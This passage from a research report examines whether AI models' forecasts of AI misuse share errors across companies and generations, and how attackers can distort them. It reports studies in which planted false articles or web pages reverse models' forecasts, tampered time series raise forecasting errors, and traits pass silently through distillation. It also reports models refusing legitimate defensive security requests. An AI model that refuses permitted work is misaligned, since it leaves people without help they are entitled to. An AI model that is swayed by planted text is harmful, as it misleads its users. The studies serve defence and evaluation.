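For a fair test, researchers would collect forecasts from individual people on the same 568 questions and calculate their error correlations in the same way. They could also correlate the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not, which would give zero for the random number generators. They would still need a human comparison, because good forecasters can agree without being mistaken. Two of them will both give an asteroid strike 1% and a close election 50%.

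Other researchers have also chosen a misleading measure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. An earlier version of the analysis used the wrong kind of correlation to predict how often all the models would fail the same problem, which made these failures look 32 times as common as expected.

### Comparing the forecasts with each other

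Comparing models' probabilities directly also removes the outcome from the measure. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compares five models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, even though they come from three companies in two countries. xAI's Grok 4 and a version of an open OpenAI model with extra training on forecasting questions differed more.

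The researchers then tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. To measure what each model added, the researchers found the best combination without it. On a scale where answering 50% scores 0 points and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although Grok ranked only third on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

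These differences are small, and the researchers gave no confidence intervals and chose the teams using the same questions they scored them on. The models also worked from research collected in advance. If all five had the same notes, that alone would have made their forecasts more alike. Still, the result gives the insurer a reason to check how a second model's past forecasts differed from the first model's, since models from different companies may make similar forecasts.

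### How often two wrong models give the same wrong answer

Similar forecasts can mean just that two models are both right. Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner test, because researchers can exclude every question that either model answered correctly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

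Kim and colleagues used existing results from two public leaderboards. The one from Stanford's Helm project covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. The one from the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
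| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after adjusting for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as size and underlying design. Most of the agreement is therefore also found between models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also agreed more often, so replacing a pair of models with better ones may not make their remaining errors more independent.

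The random baseline is too low, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would also choose the tempting ones more often, so not all of the gap between 60% and 33% is peculiar to language models. On a Colombian law benchmark, for example, models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

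*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares models with people, which most of this research does not do. Nine models from seven companies judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. Across this and two similar tests, groups of ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. The difference between models and people may be smaller than it looks, because this scoring treats a mistake that most people make as the correct answer.

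The difficulty of the questions explains little of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. All nine models agreed on 319 of the questions and were wrong on 9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

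### Shared errors inside the models

Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, an overseer might get more independent opinions by examining their internal states. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this in November with 15 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. The models came from five developers, one family each, and judged claims from five datasets on subjects such as general knowledge and film reviews.

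The researchers compared each model's own preference for "yes" or "no" with the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained to estimate from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They then correlated the errors of pairs of models, using only false claims. Because every claim is false, the correlation cannot come from differences in whether the claims are true.

The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors, averaging 0.28 against 0.25. That difference is within the margin of error, but a second type of probe showed a larger gap in the same direction, partly because both probes in a pair learned from the same examples. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but nearly all of that improvement came from the probes being more accurate.

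Pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second type of probe, that share rose slightly. The reason is that joint errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, both accept

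$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

of the false claims. Suppose each model accepts 30% of them. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 25% reduces it further, to 13.0%. An insurer who picks a less accurate second model just because it comes from another company could end up with more shared errors.

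Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset, after correcting for a tendency to answer "yes". The check misses errors in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those errors would probably worry the insurer more, because it could not tell two consistent but mistaken models from two good ones.

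These studies found that models from different companies share errors on questions with known answers. None of them tested models on AI misuse, so they can't show which kinds of attack the models would all overlook.

### What could cause a shared blind spot about misuse

The most obvious cause is training data, since developers train their models on much of the same public web. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the questions, out of a set of 198, on which every model in a panel agreed on a wrong answer. In all four genuine cases, the models had followed the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a chemical's enthalpy (its heat content) per mole when the question called for something else. Most personas on both of Lorenz and Fritz's models seem to have made a similar error on the ransom question. Models could also pick up such a habit from security articles. If most of these articles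 describe AI-assisted crime as better phishing emails, several models may give too little weight to attacks that don't involve email.

Human forecasters learn from many of the same articles as the models. Spiro compared average errors on five topics and found that, before ChatGPT was released, the crowd had overestimated the probability of events most on the topics where the models did too, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both were about 25 percentage points too high on average. These results fit the idea that models inherit human errors, but a correlation across five topics is unreliable, and there were only 16 technology questions.

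Models also share a bias in favour of AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate American salaries. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, although the matched AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for other jobs, so the result doesn't depend on one company's training. This bias could push a misuse forecast in either direction, because a model that overrates AI might overestimate how much AI helps criminals or how well AI defences work.

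Preference training is another possible cause. After a model has learned from text, developers train it further to produce the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. If raters at different companies all favour balanced, moderate answers, the companies' models may all avoid extreme probabilities. Spiro suggests that this training makes models alike, but did not test the idea. Researchers could easily test it by comparing open models' forecasts before and after preference training.

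Safety training might also make models reluctant to reason about harm. Developers train models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, and a forecaster of ransomware has to think through what an attacker would do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Three models from 2024 either refused these legitimate requests or answered too vaguely to be useful 12.2% of the time, and 34.3% of the time for malware analysis. The models failed to help more often when requests included words such as "exploit" or "payload", and when students explained that they had permission.

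Models also imitate selfish characters poorly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters and used language models to score how faithful the portrayals were. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall came between flawed but well-meaning characters and self-serving ones, who are probably the closest match to a ransomware gang. The models struggled most with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare versions of the same model with and without it.

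Neither experiment involved forecasts, so the idea that safety training makes models underestimate misuse remains a conjecture. There is some evidence against a simple version of it, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the human experts in opposite directions on the number of attackers. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, the rate of refusals and vague answers ranged from 6.6% for Meta's Llama to 19.5% for Claude, so any reluctance may differ enough between companies' models for a second model to help. An insurer can see when a model refuses, but can't tell from a forecast alone that its probability is too low. To test the conjecture, researchers could put the same misuse questions to versions of one model with and without safety training, and see which version's probabilities came closer to what happened.

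## Do newer models correct older models' errors or repeat them?

A newer model is likely to correct the errors of an older model that later events have exposed, and to repeat the rest. Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77 between models of one period, which doesn't show whether their successors will make the same errors. If an insurer replaces this year's model with next year's and gets 30% again, the new model may have inherited the old one's errors, in which case the second 30% adds little evidence. New AI systems may also have made possible a kind of attack that nothing in the record predicts, and then both forecasts can fail even if the models have nothing in common.

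### More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for this. It compares the agreement they observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

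$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would pick the same wrong answer on 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, the score is (76 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.5. A score of zero means they agree no more often than expected by chance. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top answer.

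Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more errors. But neither study compared a model with its own successor, and accuracy is only a rough guide to a model's age.

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-analysed the kind of data both studies used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, and a question that every model gets wrong because of a shared blind spot looks exactly like a hard one. When they analysed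 OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed unrelated, and a correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. We can't tell from these experiments which explanation is right.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs drawn from 18 models, estimating difficulty from models outside each pair. Some pairs failed together more often than difficulty would explain. The paper describes some of these links as crossing generations, but the clusters it names mostly contain models from about the same period, such as GPT-5 with Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or GPT-4o with Claude 3.5. If that pattern is general, each generation may lose some of its predecessors' shared errors and acquire new ones.

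Some smaller studies contradict the trend. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense with 12 models, failures overlapped most among the weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least similar to the rest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of the two best models it tested, compared with an average of 0.90 within a weaker group.

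In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including successive releases from the same developers, for one-word examples from 96 categories. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". Over time, answers from the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved closer to those of other models, while those from the latest Claude generation moved away. Parikh found no overall trend after accounting for each model's tier within its developer's range. The census measures uniformity rather than shared error, since answers like "oak" aren't mistakes.

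### Can a new model check an old one?

An insurer might ask the new model to review the old model's forecast and reasoning, but the review may be too favorable if the two models are similar. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were correct. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had outscored the smaller Qwen model by 51% to 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test.

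Later studies disagree about a related bias, judges' preference for their own answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judges still chose the other model's wrong answer so often that uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

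Models probably still have some bias toward answers from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families judged the same answers, and judges supported answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than judges from other families did. The difference persisted after the researchers controlled for human ratings of quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of medical answers, whereas *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality.

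For the insurer, errors that the reviewer can't detect matter more than a few points of favouritism. Kuai and colleagues found that the more failures a judge shared with a model, the more likely it was to accept that model's wrong answers (a correlation of about 0.5). If both generations overlook the same kind of attack, the new model probably won't flag a forecast that omits it.

### 241 models on the risk of extinction

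In the largest survey of what models forecast about AI, newer models agreed more closely than older ones. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers on 6 November 2026 how likely future progress in AI is to wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. AI researchers had answered the same question in 2023. The models had no web access, and Kauk ran each one five times at every reasoning setting and averaged the results.

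| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

Averaging five runs makes the models look slightly more alike than they are. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is still a quarter of the standard deviation among the researchers.

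Estimates varied less among newer models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released from 5 March 2026 onward and 5.5 points for those released earlier. The newer models' estimates were no higher or lower on average, but their upper bounds were higher. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest price to 13.2% at $16 per million input tokens (fragments of text). Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate, but the maximum reasoning setting raised the upper bound by 2.7 points.

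Kauk suggests that the answers echo training data, including published expert polls, and does not treat them as independent judgments. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the explanations. Kauk also considers that recent models may have some real knowledge of what they can do, which would fit the results too.

Closer agreement is not evidence of accuracy. If the average stays at 10% while the spread narrows, the averaged forecast is exactly as accurate as before. Models could converge because they had learned the truth or because they had all learned from the same poll, and nobody can use the outcome of this question to tell which happened.

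Two other studies show that models can agree with each other without being accurate. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), models agreed with each other far more than with human readers, and newer releases agreed with the readers no more than older ones did. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested how well models predict individual people's survey answers. In 8 of 10 product lines, the newest release did worse than the earlier one, and newer models' answers seemed narrower and more uniform. Those differences were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

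Kauk also asked for the most likely main cause of a catastrophe. The models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organisational failure in 1% and malicious use in almost none. The question was about extinction, so these answers don't show how much misuse the models would forecast overall. A model could consistently predict that ransomware losses will triple and still name loss of control as the most likely cause of extinction. Each model also had to pick a single cause, so if every model attributed 60% of the risk to loss of control and 40% to malicious use, none would name malicious use. The near-unanimity matters more to someone assessing engineered pathogens, because the models could all be underrating the same danger.

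### How errors pass between generations

The most direct way for a new model to repeat another model's errors is through distillation, in which a developer trains the new model (the student) to reproduce the answers of the other (the teacher). *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a student can inherit a teacher's persistent errors no matter how much data it is trained on. Suppose the correct forecast is 30%. If the teacher's answers vary between 20% and 40%, the student can learn something close to 30%, because the errors average out. If they vary between 10% and 30%, the student learns something close to 20%.

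A student model can avoid some of its teacher's errors. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller models already specialised in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%, and they gained most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. The training method also affects how many errors the student copies. In one experiment in *ErrOPD* (2026), the teacher cut lists short in 48% of its answers, while a student trained with one common method did so in about 25%.

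Models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers named cats as its favourite animal more often. A model's bias about crime could conceivably spread in the same way, and no one would find it by reading the training data.

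Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that this effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model (a LoRA) and disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. The figure before training was 9%. Developers adjust all the weights in a new model's main training, so this effect probably plays only a minor role in passing forecasting errors from older models to newer ones.

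Models can also pass on errors in a more ordinary way, through openly published text. OpenAI's o3-mini already writes the OECD's incident summaries, and models that train on those pages will learn from its account of each case. If o3-mini tends to describe AI-assisted fraud as ordinary fraud, later models may learn to underestimate AI's role. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) predicts that biases will reinforce themselves as models write more of the web. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases grow with each generation of models, but does not measure this.

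A simple model shows when an error would grow. Let $b_t$ be the bias of one generation, $h$ the bias in text by people, $s$ the share of the relevant text that the previous generation wrote, and $a$ the factor by which training amplifies the bias in its data:

$$b_{t+1} = a\,[\,s\,b_t + (1-s)\,h\,]$$

Suppose training multiplies the bias in its text by $a$, and models write a share $s$ of that text. If the text people write is unbiased, an inherited error shrinks from one model to the next whenever $a \times s$ is below 1. When models write half of the text, the error grows only if training more than doubles the bias. If people's text is biased by 4 percentage points and training multiplies bias by 1.5, the error settles at 12 points when models write half of the text, twice the 6 points it would be if they wrote none.

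*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) traced social biases in characters invented by five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and found that the biases did not change linearly or improve consistently. If newer models inherit errors directly from older ones, models from the same family should make especially similar errors, as Kim and colleagues found. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small models made rough estimates of quantities, errors were not distinguishably more correlated within families than between them. Sources that models have in common may therefore matter more than inheritance from older models.

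Training data also contains outcomes, which can correct earlier errors. If a 2026 model underestimates ransomware losses, its successor can learn the actual total from the FBI's next report. The successor gets no such correction for frauds that nobody recorded as AI-assisted or for catastrophes that haven't happened.

### What a forecaster could know before Claude Mythos Preview

A forecast can also fail because a new AI system changes what attackers can do. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The clearest advance was in writing exploits, which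 take advantage of known software flaws.

Consider two forecasters without search tools, one with training data up to December 2025 and the other up to March 2026:

| Fact | Data to December 2025 | Data to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking ability was rising quickly | Available | Available |
| Claude Opus 4.6 made a notable jump in February | Unavailable | Available |
| A model well ahead of the trend would appear in April | Unavailable | Unavailable |
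| Anthropic would restrict access to it | Unavailable | Unavailable |

The first forecaster would have had good reason to expect progress. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it has tracked AI cyber capabilities since 2023 and that they were already improving rapidly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, calls the abilities of 2025's models sophisticated and identifies the February jump. By extending Epoch AI's trend, a forecaster could have expected an AI system as capable as Mythos Preview in about November 2026. That forecast would have correctly predicted improvement but put it seven months too late.

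In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip writes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition described real incidents. A forecaster model trained mostly on the older discussion could treat AI-assisted hacking as more speculative than it had become.

Whether the jump broke the trend depends on what the trend includes. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that it did not, given the model's larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. A forecaster who knew Anthropic's plans could have used that information, but outsiders mostly could not, whether human or AI.

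A search tool solves part of the problem. From 7 April, an older model with web access could read about Mythos Preview, but it would still have had to work out what the news meant for crime. Epoch AI found that publicly recorded serious software flaws at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. This rise may reflect spending as well as better AI, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search for flaws. In the heavily checked program curl, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw. Earlier models might have found many of the flaws recorded elsewhere if someone had paid for an equally thorough search.

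AI that can find and exploit software flaws could also either increase or reduce ransomware attacks. Attackers will have fewer flaws to use if defenders find and fix them first, but Epoch AI expects that wide access to exploit-writing AI would require much faster repairs to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. An insurer's forecast therefore depends on who gets this ability and when, as well as on the ability itself.

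The jump also affected SaferAI's risk models, because Mythos Preview scores close to the maximum on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks those models are based on. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", which means an annual forecast can go out of date well before anyone can score it.

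### Do accuracy gains outweigh shared errors?

Newer models are generally more accurate, so they have fewer errors to share. This can outweigh a large increase in correlation, as these invented figures for yes-or-no questions show:

| | Two older models | Two newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 30% | 10% |
| Error correlation | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both models wrong | 13.2% | 6.4% |
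| Chance of error when the models agree | 20% | 7% |
| Chance that one is wrong when the other is | 44% | 64% |

The insurer should prefer the newer pair, even though its error correlation is three times as high, because its two models are wrong together half as often and their agreement is more trustworthy. But the second model exposes only 36% of the first one's errors, compared with 56% for the older pair. *Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes that progress generally follows this pattern, with errors unique to one model disappearing faster than shared ones. It bases this assumption partly on the results of Goel and of Kim, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

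Average accuracy is also a weak measure of how well models forecast new kinds of misuse. Suppose that 10 questions out of 1,000 concern an attack that no model's training data describes. The older model gets all ten wrong, along with 300 of the other 990. If the newer model also gets all ten wrong but misses only 100 of the others, the overall error rate still falls from 31% to 11%, even though the errors on those ten questions might cost the insurer the most.

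No one seems to have published a test of whether newer models repeat older models' errors in forecasting misuse. Researchers could ask models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 the same questions and correlate their errors, using only questions that resolved after the newest model's training data ended.

The insurer can get a weaker indication without waiting for outcomes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well different models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts compress together, which reveals shared structure. Pairs with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the association was modest, averaging −0.22. A successor that writes much like its predecessor is therefore somewhat more likely to repeat its mistakes.

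## Can misusers distort the forecast?

Misusers can distort an AI forecast, at least in experiments, and the easiest way seems to be a false news article. A ransomware gang might want insurers and their customers to expect few attacks, so that they spend less on defence. A bettor on prediction markets might want to push a forecast up or down. Either could try to influence the historical data, the news and web pages that an LLM analyst retrieves, the market prices it consults, or its instructions.

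### Historical data

An early test, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), had eight forecasters predict the next 48 values of a series from the previous 96. It then altered the past values by about 2% of the series' average, either at random or in a way designed to spoil the forecast. The table shows some of the resulting squared errors. TimeGPT is a pretrained forecasting model, and iTransformer is a smaller model trained on the series it forecasts.

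| Forecaster and series | Unaltered data | Random changes | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, road traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| TimeGPT, road traffic | 1.890 | 1.848 | 1.918 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimeGPT, electricity transformers | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| iTransformer, road traffic | 1.081 | 1.103 | 1.097 |

The deliberate changes raised GPT-4's error on traffic by 76%. TimeGPT's error more than doubled on exchange rates but barely changed on the other two series. Liu and colleagues conclude that the large models are generally less robust than the small ones.

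Later tests found larger effects. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tampered with the inputs of six pretrained forecasting models. With full access to the model's inner workings, they raised the error of Google's TimesFM to as much as 50 times its normal level. When they could only submit data and read the forecasts, they raised it to between two and five times the normal level. The error of another model, UniTS, never exceeded about 2.5 times its normal level. These figures are averages over input changes of several sizes, some large enough that a person might have noticed them.

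Pretrained forecasting models also perform badly when their input data has accidental faults. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 models, and three pretrained ones were among the most accurate on clean data but the least robust to corrupted data. In *EIDOS* (2026), random noise at 20% of a series' standard deviation was enough to raise the error of the model Chronos-2 by 9%.

Real tampering would be harder than in some of these experiments. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that earlier tests could alter the same data point differently in overlapping forecasts. A real record has only one value for each date. *TimeGuard* (2026), which studies tampering with training data, criticises a previous study for assuming that an attacker controls every input variable, although the data usually come from many sources.

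Counts of AI misuse are especially hard to alter by small amounts, because a misuser can only add or hide whole incidents. The hacking site lists about three attacks a month for 2023 to 2025, and 2% of that is 0.06 of an attack. To add an incident to the AI Incident Database, a misuser has to get a false report past its human editors. A gang can hide one just by keeping quiet about its use of AI, which adds to the gaps that reporting bias already leaves. A few entries can still change the forecast a great deal when the series is this short, as the log-linear fit showed.

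### News and web pages

An LLM analyst is easier to reach with false information, because anyone can publish a web page. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) added false articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones. They tested three forecasters built on small open models, using 500 ForecastBench questions with known answers. In one test, adding a single false article per question moved 56% of the forecasts that had disagreed with it from one side of 50% to the other. Simply rerunning the same forecaster moved about 12% across.

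The most accurate forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.18 to 0.37 when it was given five articles against each of its forecasts, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. One forecaster put the chance that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 at 15%, then at 95% after reading five false reports of financial trouble. Tether stayed solvent. It made almost no difference whether the articles were labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site.

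A gang would more likely want to push forecasts down, and an insurer might not notice this in the scores. When all the false articles argued that the event would not happen, the most accurate forecaster's Brier score improved slightly, from 0.184 to 0.177, because only 15% of the events happened and the forecaster had been overestimating their likelihood. So for rare kinds of misuse, a manipulated forecaster can score better than one that hasn't been manipulated, until an attack happens.

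Larger models are vulnerable too. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested models from five companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions about share prices and questions from prediction markets. When the retrieved text included one false article, the models reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had contradicted the article and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had done so. A genuine article in the same position changed far fewer forecasts, so most of the effect came from the false claim.

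The models could not reliably tell the false articles from the genuine ones. When the researchers showed them each passage separately and asked whether it was fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the false passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. A forecaster that discarded every flagged passage would lose much of the real news. While forecasting, the models rarely mentioned that a passage might be fabricated.

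Average accuracy also hid the damage on the share-price questions, where the models had to predict the direction of a price:

| Share-price questions | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 52% |
| Article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| Article pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |

The forecaster had in effect adopted the guesses in the attacker's false articles. Those guesses were right about half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

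A false article must also reach the forecaster. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, one of them xAI's, from published descriptions. Because these systems search widely, they found the article in about 90% of runs, compared with 17% for a forecaster that searched once. But the archives they searched held only 3,000 to 4,500 passages, and a search of the whole web might miss the article far more often. False articles also had less effect with time, reversing 72% of opposing forecasts at seven days and 54% at thirty. None of these studies tested a year-long forecast like the insurer's.

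Ordinary chatbots can repeat claims planted on the live web. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on a personal website that named Germain as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and two Google systems were repeating the claim, but Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). The OECD's incident monitor listed the experiment as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), so it also added slightly to the historical data.

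In another test, the software company Ahrefs invented a paperweight manufacturer and put conflicting stories about it online. Almost all of the eight AI platforms it tested used false information from other sites despite denials on the manufacturer's own page. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* recounts a dispute over how to interpret the results. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes Cornell University research that found a similar weakness in AI research agents, which can pick up false claims from ordinary users' posts.

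Chatbots resisted state propaganda better than they resisted Germain's story about hot dogs. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and found that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Widely discussed stories attract corrections, whereas nobody else had written about Germain's hot dogs. A chatbot asked about an obscure kind of fraud would probably also find little to contradict a false claim.

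### Market prices

An LLM analyst that copies market prices will also copy any manipulation of them. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed bets in randomly chosen markets on the platform Manifold to move the price up or down by five percentage points, and left other markets alone for comparison. The experiment covered 817 markets and excluded those that were more expensive to move, so no bet cost more than about $2. Other traders partly reversed the change, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, or with a forecast of the same event on Metaculus, were harder to manipulate.

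Large bettors can move bigger markets, though *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found in a simulation that the distortion was temporary. If the model simply copied the market price, a five-point drop would lower the insurer's forecast from 30% to 25%. If 30% was right, this would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.05², or 0.0025, which is too little to notice. Few markets cover AI misuse, so market manipulation matters less for now, but a new market on an obscure kind of attack would probably have few traders and be cheap to move.

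Traders sometimes manipulate the outcome as well. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studied bets on cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket, where a single price reading decided who won. Some traders made $8.2 million on the manipulated contracts and only broke even on the rest. Signs of manipulation largely disappeared after August 2026, when Polymarket began using an average price. Averaging would not protect a bet on AI misuse, because a gang can decide whether to attack before the deadline.

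### Instructions

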